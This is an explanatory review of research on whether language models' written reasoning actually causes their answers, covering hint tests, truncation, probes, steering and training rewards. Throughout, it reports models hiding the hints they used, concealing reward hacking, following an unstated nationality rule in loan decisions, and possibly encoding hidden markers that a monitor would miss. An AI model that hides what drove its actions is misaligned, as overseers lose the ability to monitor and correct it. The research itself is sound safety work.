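# Training language models so that their written reasoning causes their actions

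## What it means for written reasoning to cause an action

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer or, when it runs as an agent, before it acts. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. Developers train models to produce it largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training procedure makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The chain of thought helps models with hard problems, and someone who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application can read what it wrote just beforehand.

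A model's written reasoning can come before its answer without causing it. The model can reach the answer in some other way and write a plausible argument for it, and that argument looks like reasoning that did cause the answer. Several research groups have therefore tried to train models so that their reasoning causes their answers or actions.

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice biology question. Someone then adds a line to the prompt saying that a Stanford professor favours C, and the model switches to C. Its chain of thought discusses the enzymes, compares the options and chooses C without mentioning the professor. The added line was the only difference between the two prompts, so it caused the switch (leaving aside randomness in sampling), but a reader couldn't tell that from the chain of thought.

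Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe such cases in terms of two routes. Information can travel from the prompt into the chain of thought and from there into the answer, or it can go straight from the prompt to the answer. Both routes are always open in an ordinary model. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token can draw on everything before it, so the answer can draw on the question and the mention of the professor as well as the reasoning. Nothing in the architecture makes the answer depend on the reasoning. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, use the term causal chain for the desired arrangement, in which the prompt shapes the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. They use the term common cause when the prompt drives the answer and the written reasoning does not. In that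 case, the model has a hidden belief about the answer, and the chain of thought explains that belief.

A hint's direct effect on a model's answer can be measured separately from its indirect effect through the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran models with and without a hint, then swapped the chains of thought between the two prompts. They measured each effect as the rise in the probability of the hinted answer. Pairing the hinted prompt with the reasoning from the unhinted run gives the direct effect, because that reasoning was written without the hint. Pairing the plain prompt with the reasoning from the hinted run gives the indirect effect, because the hint can then act only through the text. They did this for chains of thought that never mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable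 from zero for all three of their small models on all three question sets, and it was sometimes larger than the direct effect. A hint that gave the answer in a metadata tag acted mostly directly, while a subtler one, black squares next to the favoured option, acted mostly through the text.

So the biology example is ambiguous as it stands. The professor may have influenced the answer directly, or may have biased the reasoning, which then led the model to answer C.

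### Causal reliance, sufficiency and completeness

Three properties help distinguish such cases. An answer shows *causal reliance* on the chain of thought if changing the reasoning changes the answer; Jia and colleagues call this necessity. A chain of thought is *sufficient* if it alone determines the answer. In that case H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer A that remains once the chain C is known, is low. The chain is *complete* if it contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer. In that case I(P; A | C), the further information about the answer that the prompt P provides once the chain is known, should be close to zero. Jia and colleagues estimate all three properties with entropies and gradients.

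A model's answer can causally rely on its written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out a step. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24, plus 10. It writes that 17 × 24 is 408 and answers 418. If an experimenter changes the 408 to 407, the answer becomes 417, so the answer causally relies on the text. But a reader who saw only the text would answer 408, because the model took the "plus 10" directly from the prompt without writing it down.

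In the enzyme example, the text argues for C and concludes C, so it is sufficient. It is incomplete because it doesn't mention the professor. If the experimenter swaps in an argument for B and the model still answers C, then the answer doesn't causally rely on the text either.

Written reasoning can be complete without causing the action. For example, a model that has to call heads or tails might write that it will just pick one, and then pick one. The text leaves nothing out, because nothing in the prompt favoured either side. But a reader could not tell from it which side the model would call, and rewriting it would not change the call.

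The three properties are logically independent in these everyday senses, as Jia and colleagues say, but the formulas are slightly less so. I(P; A | C) is never larger than H(A | C), because the prompt cannot remove more uncertainty about the answer than remains after reading the chain of thought. If a chain of thought ends by stating an answer and the model then gives that answer, it therefore scores near zero on both, whether or not it mentions the professor. Completeness in the everyday sense is stricter, because the text has to contain what actually influenced the answer.

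*Faithfulness* is the general term for how well the chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Jia and colleagues hold that a faithful chain needs all three properties. Most experiments measure only one of them, or something close to one, so a claim that a training method "improves faithfulness" is hard to interpret without knowing what was measured.

Whether the text caused the answer is a separate question from whether the model keeps writing after it has the answer, and from whether the text entails the answer. A model may work out a sum in its third sentence and spend twenty more checking it. The third sentence caused the answer, even though most of the text came afterwards. A valid proof entails its theorem even if the model had memorised the theorem and would have stated it after any proof. A model may also follow a bad argument to a conclusion the argument doesn't entail.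 *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) studies timing by tracing the predicted answer through the reasoning and counting how often it switches and how many tokens come after the decision. Even when that token count is large, an early sentence may have caused the answer.

### Cutting the reasoning short

One of the two basic tests is to interrupt the model's reasoning and make it answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) took a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. They cut each chain before the first sentence and after every sentence, and each time made the model answer immediately from what was left, which produced a *forced answer*. If the forced answer after no reasoning or one sentence already matches the final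 answer, the rest of the reasoning did not change the outcome. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the model generates it after already reaching its conclusion.

How much the reasoning mattered varied widely by task. On two sets of school science questions and a third, similar set, having the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Reliance on the reasoning correlated only weakly with how much the reasoning raised accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, showed the second-highest reliance, but the chain of thought raised accuracy on it by only about one percentage point.

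An early match shows that the model could have reached its answer without the remaining text, but not that it would have ignored that text if it had supported a different answer. Testing that requires damaging the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this too, by putting a mistake into one sentence, letting the model continue from there, and looking at the answer. They summarised both tests with a score that rises as the answer changes more often. On all eight tasks, the score was higher for mistakes than for cuts (0.21 against 0.12 on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and 0.52 against 0.44 on AQuA). Some of that gap may be noise, because the model rewrote the rest of its reasoning after each mistake. But it fits the idea that a model can be misled by reasoning it doesn't need.

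A model's capability also affects how much its answers depend on its written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did, presumably because the larger model could more often answer correctly without reasoning. When Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's chains of thought with random ones, its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition and from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication. The same model can therefore rely on its written reasoning almost entirely or hardly at all, depending on whether it can do the calculation without it.

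The method is still in use, though the chains of 2023 averaged four sentences and current ones often run to thousands of tokens. In the usual form for multiple-choice questions, described in *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers cut the reasoning off at some step, ask for the answer, and record the probability the model gives to each of the four options. Repeating this at successive steps produces a *confidence trajectory*, a record of how probable an answer was as the reasoning went on. A trajectory that is high from the start suggests that the answer came before the reasoning. This is common in some kinds of tasks. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model answered forecasting questions without reasoning first, and on 67% of the test questions its answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy slightly, mostly on hard but answerable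 questions.

Lanham and colleagues claimed only that their test can rule out one way for reasoning to be unfaithful. They could not check the written reasoning against the model's real reasoning process, because nobody has independent access to that process. Post-hoc reasoning may even happen to describe it correctly.

### Planting a hint

The other basic test runs the professor example at scale. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they planted features that favoured a particular answer, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options among the worked examples in the prompt. The answers moved towards the favoured option, and the chains of thought did not mention the planted features.

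In Young's version, the model answers each question first without a hint and then with a hint that points to a wrong option. Only cases where the model switches to the hinted option are kept. For each of these, a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the chain of thought acknowledges that the hint played a part. The *hint acknowledgement rate* is the share of these cases in which it does. If the model switches to the hinted option on 30 of 100 questions and its reasoning acknowledges the hint's part in 12 of them, the rate is 12/30, or 40%.

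The best-known results are in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, which tested six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer key in the metadata and a claim of unauthorised access to the answers. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so lack of space alone does not explain the omissions.

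Chen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, would fix this by itself. Models acknowledged hints modestly more often at first, but then the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, a form of *reward hacking* (scoring well without doing the task as intended), they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. These two findings are much of the reason researchers study other training methods.

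Hint acknowledgement rates depend heavily on how they are measured. When Young tested twelve models with openly available weights, they acknowledged hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its earlier figure, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a judge applying a broader definition of acknowledgement. On the same 10,276 cases, two ways of judging gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The kind of hint made a larger difference. Models acknowledged a supposed earlier answer of their own only 35.5% of the time, against 79.4% for stolen answers. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models or training methods within one study, but nearly useless for comparisons across studies. Researchers also dispute whether failing to mention a hint shows unfaithfulness, because the hint may have affected the answer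 through the written reasoning.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests for the same problem without them. Models answered pairs of reversed questions, such as whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river, where one answer must be yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, reasoning about hemispheres. It also answered no to the second 126 times out of 200, in at least one case arguing that "south of" means little across continents. Across 4,834 pairs, the share with this kind of systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to about 13% for GPT-4o-mini. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that the reversed wording might just lead models to recall different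 facts, but they think the pattern is too regular for that to explain it. The reasoning models did much better on this test than on planted hints.

### What a reward for the right answer leaves open

Training can produce written reasoning that has no effect on the model's action, largely because of what the training rewards. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer or action. In the formal description given by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, every step of the response earns zero except the last. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese model of that name, describes using this approach to train a first version of the model. The developers rewarded correct answers and the use of tags to mark off the reasoning. They deliberately put no constraint on the reasoning itself because they suspected that human ideas of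 good reasoning would hold the model back. The model's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from an earlier paper by the same company, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model produces a group of complete responses, each with its chain of thought and its answer. These are called *rollouts*. GRPO then scores each rollout against the rest of its group:

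advantage = (reward of this rollout − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive *advantage* makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose a group of four rollouts has rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Suppose also that the first rollout got its answer by working through the problem, while the second took its answer from a hint and then wrote a plausible derivation. Both answers are right, so both rollouts get +1. Under outcome rewards, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the update reinforces the second rollout's derivation just as it reinforces the first's. If the third rollout reasoned honestly but made a mistake in the last line, all of its reasoning gets −1. The full method also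 limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither term depends on whether the reasoning produced the answer.

One remedy is an *auxiliary reward*, an amount added to the outcome reward or the advantage for some other property. If the first rollout earned an extra 0.2 for reasoning that was shown to matter, the rewards would be 1.2, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages roughly +1.17, +0.81, −0.99 and −0.99. The two correct rollouts would no longer count the same. The difficulty is deciding what should earn the 0.2.

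Outcome rewards may still strengthen causal reliance. On a problem that the model cannot solve without reasoning, rollouts that make good use of their reasoning are right more often, so the reward favours them. Fu and colleagues found that models trained on checkable answers came closer to the causal chain than ordinary language models did, and kept improving as training continued. However, *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) summarises other recent work as showing that outcome training raises accuracy without making the chain of thought faithful or causally important. That summary draws partly on *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). The disagreement is probably due in part to method, since Fu and colleagues swapped in random reasoning, whereas the latter study cuts the reasoning short and checks how early the final answer becomes likely. The tasks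 may also contribute. When a model can already answer without reasoning, or from a hint, rollouts that use their reasoning earn the same reward as rollouts that ignore it.

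## Decisions made before the reasoning, and the arguments for training against them

If a model has chosen its action before it writes any reasoning, its activations at that point should contain some trace of the choice. Activations are the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text and uses to choose the next token. Researchers can record them after the model has read the prompt but before it writes anything, then train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict from them what the model will eventually do.

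### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this for a simple action, calling a software tool. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a user's request and a list of tools, such as a weather lookup. Each model reasoned and then either called a tool or didn't. The probe multiplies each activation in x by a learned weight in w, adds the results, and converts the sum into a probability of a tool call, 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)).

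Before the first word of reasoning, the probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random prompt that led to a tool call above a random prompt that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score dropped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, but was nearly perfect by the end. The probe's predictions before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

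That accuracy doesn't show that the model had decided before it began reasoning. Suppose a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume. A probe that detects only the mismatch between the request and the tool will predict that the model won't call it, even if the model makes that decision entirely in its reasoning. Similarly, a teacher can look at an exam paper and predict which questions a student will get right before the student has thought about any of them.

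So Esakkiraja and colleagues also interfered with the activations, a technique called steering. They averaged the activations for prompts that led to a tool call (μ₊) and for prompts that didn't (μ₋), and took the difference, v = μ₊ − μ₋. Then they added a multiple of v to the activations h as the model ran:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. They tested this on 100 new prompts for each combination of model, benchmark and direction, choosing prompts on which the model had originally made the opposite decision. They report flipping 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest settings the range was 11% to 79%, and both extremes came from GLM-Z1-9B. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

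The written reasoning usually supported the steered decision. When asked to "play baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B without steering wrote that it couldn't play songs. With steering, it noted the same mismatch, suggested that the user might want the volume function, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models sorted the steered responses into six categories. On one benchmark, they agreed on the category of 58 responses in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained made-up facts, settings or user wishes. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it.

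Steering the model away from tools produced a different pattern, with long, hedging deliberation in 18 of the 27 agreed flips on the same benchmark. In one case, the model had been about to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton, but under steering its reasoning dwelt on whether the city name needed a state, and it ended up not searching.

These flips fit the idea that the choice comes first and the reasoning justifies it, but they don't establish it. The researchers computed v from activations before the reasoning, but they added it throughout the model's output. It may have biased the reasoning, which then led to the tool call. One of their own comparisons points that way. At the strongest setting, pushes towards a tool flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on one benchmark when it reasoned first, and only 29% when it answered without reasoning. If the reasoning had no effect, leaving it out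 shouldn't have protected the model so well. (A longer response also receives more steering, so the comparison isn't clean.)

### An early answer that reasoning can overturn

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found similar early signals in five small chat models without special training in reasoning. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contained an anachronism or whether a claim about sport was plausible. Before the reasoning began, probes scored above 0.98 on the questions about anachronisms and acceptable behaviour. They were weakest on logic puzzles, where they scored 0.69 to 0.88. Reasoning also helped most on these puzzles, raising the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65.4% to 89.6%.

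Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than equally strong steering in random directions. Some of the steered responses included a made-up premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others contained true premises but drew the wrong conclusion from them. In one, the model wrote again that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then labelled the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. The written argument can't explain an answer like that, so the steering must have affected the answer other than through the text. But this steering also continued until the end of the response, and Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may have acted directly on the answer's words.

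A simpler test, without a probe, gives better evidence of whether the reasoning affected the answers. On anachronism questions, the models changed their answers only 2% to 14% of the time when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, but 52% to 78% of the time when the replacement was a subtly wrong argument for the opposite answer. The models usually didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers, but they often abandoned those answers when the reasoning contradicted them.

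An early leaning therefore does not prove that the later reasoning has no effect on the answer. But in normal use the model writes its own reasoning, and it may seldom write anything that goes against its leaning. An overseer would want to know how often it does, and neither the probe nor the swapped argument measures that.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues tested one, GPT-OSS 20B, their probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering worked hardly better than random steering. They suspect that reasoning training moves the decision into the text. The failure could also be technical, because GPT-OSS sends each token through a changing selection of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering tests because they thought this design needed a different technique, but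 their probes did predict the model's tool calls before its reasoning began.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer settles

Even when a model needs to reason, it may not need all the reasoning it writes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where the answer settles. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence i, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence in that answer, pᵢ. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. If confidence starts at 0.20 and goes to 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 over four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence.

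Confidence in the answer usually rose abruptly. In GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Where this jump occurred depended mostly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. The later reasoning often read like real deliberation, with hedges and rechecks, but confidence in the answer stayed high.

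Scalena and colleagues then altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. When the researchers altered the early part, they also removed everything after it, so no later reasoning could correct the mistakes, whereas altering the later part left the decisive sentences intact. The later text also had some influence, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

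They call the text after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning it accompanies the process without affecting the result. They also caution that it may do other things, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with a follow-up question. Their analysis left out questions that the models answered correctly without reasoning, so it covers cases where the early reasoning mattered and does not estimate how often a model needs no reasoning.

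*Reasoning Theater* does include such cases. It compares how soon a probe can predict the final answer with how soon another language model can tell from the text which answer the reasoning has reached. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start and the other model caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two improved more nearly together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between their rates of improvement, which is zero when they improve in step, was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap was smaller on the harder questions but still well above zero.

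In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% from the beginning, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Some deliberative language is genuine, though. In responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, backtracking, reconsideration and announced realisations were less than half as frequent per step as in other responses.

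In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of mismatch across nine models and seven benchmarks. At each step they checked whether the model internally gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches their detectors flagged, the model kept writing after its internal answer had stopped changing. Replacing the text of those steps had almost no effect on accuracy.

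More surprisingly, reasoning tended to raise accuracy most in the settings where this agreement was lowest. This seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, where the mismatch was worst on easy questions, but reasoning can both raise accuracy a lot and show poor timing if the first few sentences are essential and many more follow. Training that only removes late, redundant text would shorten such responses, but it would not correct cases where the answer was fixed before the first sentence.

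### How outcome rewards keep unused reasoning

*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary write-up by Andy Arditi and colleagues, shows a model learning a rule without writing it down. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with GRPO to assess loan applications. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, with small additional rewards for using the right format. The researchers instructed the model to judge whether the applicant was likely to repay, without mentioning nationality.

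After training, the model followed the nationality rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases but never gave nationality as a reason. Two applicants differed only in nationality, and each had expenses $1,090 above income. The model called the shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian and a high risk for the American.

Most of the model's decisions followed its written reasoning rather than the nationality in the prompt. Arditi and colleagues tested this by taking 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switching the nationality in the prompt, keeping the reasoning, and having the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. The answers therefore causally relied on the reasoning even though it was badly incomplete, which shows that making an answer depend on the text does not ensure that the text discloses what shaped it.

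A second test, reported in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, gave a different result. When Arditi made the trained model decide at once, without reasoning, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a decision. Half the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would give about 50%. Roughly half to two-thirds of the model's learned improvement over chance therefore remained without any reasoning. The model could often apply the rule directly, but when there was written reasoning, its decision followed that reasoning.

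The post calls reasoning of this kind *vestigial*, after organs that have lost their function, and explains how it could arise under outcome rewards. At first, a model may be right more often when it writes out the relevant consideration, so training favours writing it. Once the model can decide equally well without writing, that advantage disappears, but nothing removes the text unless training also penalises length. This could explain why hint acknowledgement improves early in outcome training and then levels off.

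Further training might even reduce the reliance on written reasoning that Arditi and colleagues found. A model samples its reasoning with some randomness, so the reasoning will occasionally point to the wrong decision, while the nationality in the prompt is always right. A reward for correct decisions should therefore slowly favour using the prompt directly and ignoring the reasoning. A run of at most 300 training steps is too short to settle this prediction, which also applies only to tasks that the model can do without writing. But if it is correct, an auxiliary reward for using the reasoning would have to keep counteracting the outcome reward. If developers later removed the auxiliary reward, its effect could fade.

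### Why the cause matters to an overseer

Much of the interest in causal training comes from the hope of supervising AI systems by reading their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues described this hope in a widely cited 2025 paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), they argue that this kind of monitoring is an excellent tool, but that developers have it by luck and it is not guaranteed to last.

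Written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even when it doesn't shape the output, because a model could choose an action in advance and then truthfully write down why. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, therefore go a little too far in holding that a monitor learns something from the reasoning only if it shapes the output. But an outcome reward does not train the model to keep such a report true. If the text has no effect on the action, it can drift into any plausible story without lowering the reward. The best argument for causal objectives seems to be that they make the action depend on the text, so a change in the text can change the action and therefore the reward.

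A text-level objective, which scores the content of the reasoning, doesn't make that reasoning cause the model's actions. A model whose reasoning has no effect on its actions can earn the reward by writing better reasoning and acting exactly as before. Penalising bad thoughts in the text can also teach a model to act on them without writing them down. Developers may apply such pressure by accident, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists two ways this could happen. The chain of thought can end up in what the grader sees, or habits learned for the graded answer can carry over to the reasoning, since the same model writes both.

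Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest training against early decisions directly, by penalising a model when a probe can confidently predict its decision before the reasoning starts. They haven't tested this. A crude version would penalise a model for immediately choosing a weather tool when asked about the weather, which isn't a fault.

One might also doubt that any of this training is necessary, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning has to use that reasoning. Jia and Mu's experiments partly support this objection. Like Lanham and colleagues, they put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. When they altered numbers, Gemma 2 9B reached a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school word problems and 64.5% of the time on hard multi-step arithmetic. A dangerous plan with many steps is presumably more like the hard arithmetic, so the model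 would have to use its written reasoning, which a monitor could read.

Jia and Mu tested only one model that had learned from a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Its rate of wrong answers rose much less, from 5.1% on the school problems to 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, where Gemma's was 40.9%. The model might have ignored its reasoning, or it might have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as good reasoning should. Jia and Mu couldn't reliably tell how often each happened, because their estimates depended heavily on how they instructed the judge. The same ambiguity would affect any training method that rewards a model for answering wrongly when its reasoning is damaged.

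Difficulty is also a weak safeguard because it depends on the model. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, a probe could generally predict the answers of larger models earlier in their reasoning, so a problem that one model has to reason through in writing may not require this of its successor. Many decisions that matter to people are also easy to make. For example, rejecting a loan because the applicant is American requires no working out.

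A harder problem for causal objectives is that the text can cause the action without being understandable. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* points out that the loan model could learn to put a marker in its reasoning whenever the applicant is Canadian, then look for that marker when it decides. The marker could be a phrase such as "minor concern". A reward for causal reliance alone would reinforce this, since changing the phrase would change the decision, but a loan officer reading the file would see only a remark about the applicant's finances.

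## Rewarding answers that change when the reasoning is cut short

An auxiliary reward for causal reliance needs a score for every rollout, and cutting the reasoning short provides one with fairly little compute. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a team based mainly at Stanford University turned Lanham and colleagues' cut-off test into such a score. They added a second score for whether a reader could get the answer from the text, because an answer can depend on reasoning too vague for anyone else to follow.

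### Scoring importance and sufficiency

The first score is *Causal Importance of Reasoning*, or CIR. The researchers cut a chain of T tokens after each token k, force an answer, and record p_k, the probability that the model gives to the answer it originally chose. They compare each p_k with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning, and average the differences:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

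JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. With m = (p + q)/2, the formula is

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

where KL(p‖m) = p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)). JS is zero when p and q are equal and can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69.

Suppose the answer's probability is 0.95 after the full reasoning. If it was 0.1 at an early cut-off, then m is 0.525, the two KL terms are about 0.41 and 0.45, and JS is about 0.43. If it was already 0.9 at that point, JS is only about 0.005.

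Because CIR is an average over the whole chain, it depends on when the probability moves as well as how far. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.95 after 20% of the reasoning, CIR is about 0.09. If the same jump comes after 90% of the reasoning, CIR is about 0.39, although the answer depended on the reasoning equally in both cases. The Stanford team take a CIR close to zero as a sign that the answer was fixed before the model began to write. That is reasonable for a value like 0.005, but a value just under 0.1 could also come from a model that worked out the answer early and then checked it at length.

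The second score is *Sufficiency of Reasoning*, or SR. A program first deletes any exact copy of the answer from the chain of thought. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then uses the remaining reasoning to produce an answer, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Using GPT-4.1-mini instead gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.97.

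The team acknowledges that SR is a lenient test, because reasoning can pass it with steps missing. It also doesn't detect hidden influences. In the biology example, the argument for C would score 1 without mentioning the professor.

A model could also pass by copying the question into its reasoning, since the reader would then have the question both times. A stricter variant, SR−, therefore deletes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer.

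### Outcome rewards on forty puzzles

The team first used these scores to see what ordinary outcome training does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model that had not learned to reason at length, using GRPO on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and grade. The tasks ranged from geometry to rotating a grid of numbers. The researchers chose tasks that the model could already solve some of the time but still had plenty of room to improve on, and gave it 20,000 examples of each.

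CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low scores tended to end with low scores. The rank correlation between starting and final values was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

Some of the reasoning became almost empty. On a small sudoku, the trained model restated the rules, wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers, and then gave its answer without deducing anything. A Llama model of the same size was trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. By the end of training, its chain of thought was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

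To check whether the reasoning helped, the team trained separate models to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned finished about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than those that didn't. On the other tasks, they finished 18 points more accurate. This control is more convincing than CIR alone because it doesn't depend on how the model reacts to an unnatural interruption. It shows that the model could learn to do the low-scoring tasks without writing anything down.

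Outcome training reliably raised both scores on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Both scores also rose on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, where accuracy went from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Presumably the model couldn't make such large gains in accuracy without learning to use its reasoning.

A sample from the trained model shows that reasoning can meet both tests and still be wrong. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The model instead described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. A reader would get the right answer from this incorrect description, and the model may have got it the same way.

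### Other evidence on outcome training

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) reached a more favourable but still mixed result in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They took two small models that had already learned to write long reasoning and trained them on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following or mixtures of these. Then they planted hints and asked another model to judge from the chain of thought whether a hint had affected the answer. Their score is the share of affected cases that this monitor catches multiplied by the share of unaffected cases that it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 70% scores 0.56.

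The score rose early and depended heavily on the training data. Within the first 300 steps, the best gain ranged from 0.06 with science data to 0.17 with instruction-following data. The next 500 steps added at most 0.09, and with mathematics data the score fell by 0.04. These figures compare the best points reached in each period, so they probably slightly overstate the benefit of training. Higher accuracy didn't reliably go with a higher score.

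Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and closer attention to the prompt, rather than to stronger reliance on the reasoning. They found that monitoring scores tended to rise as the answer's tokens attended less to the reasoning and more to the prompt. But attention weights are a poor guide to what caused an answer, and a more direct test gives some evidence against this explanation. When the researchers swapped the conclusion at the end of the reasoning, versions of Qwen3-4B with higher monitoring scores were generally more likely to follow the new conclusion. The pattern was less consistent in the other model.

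Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, found that reinforcement learning could weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its answers. They began a model's reasoning with a flawed argument for an answer it hadn't favoured, then had it continue. A model passed an item if the argument changed the position taken in its reasoning or its answer, and its responses with and without the argument were both coherent. It could reject the argument, but it had to say what was wrong with it. Twelve openly available models failed on 49.7% of the items that the researchers could score.

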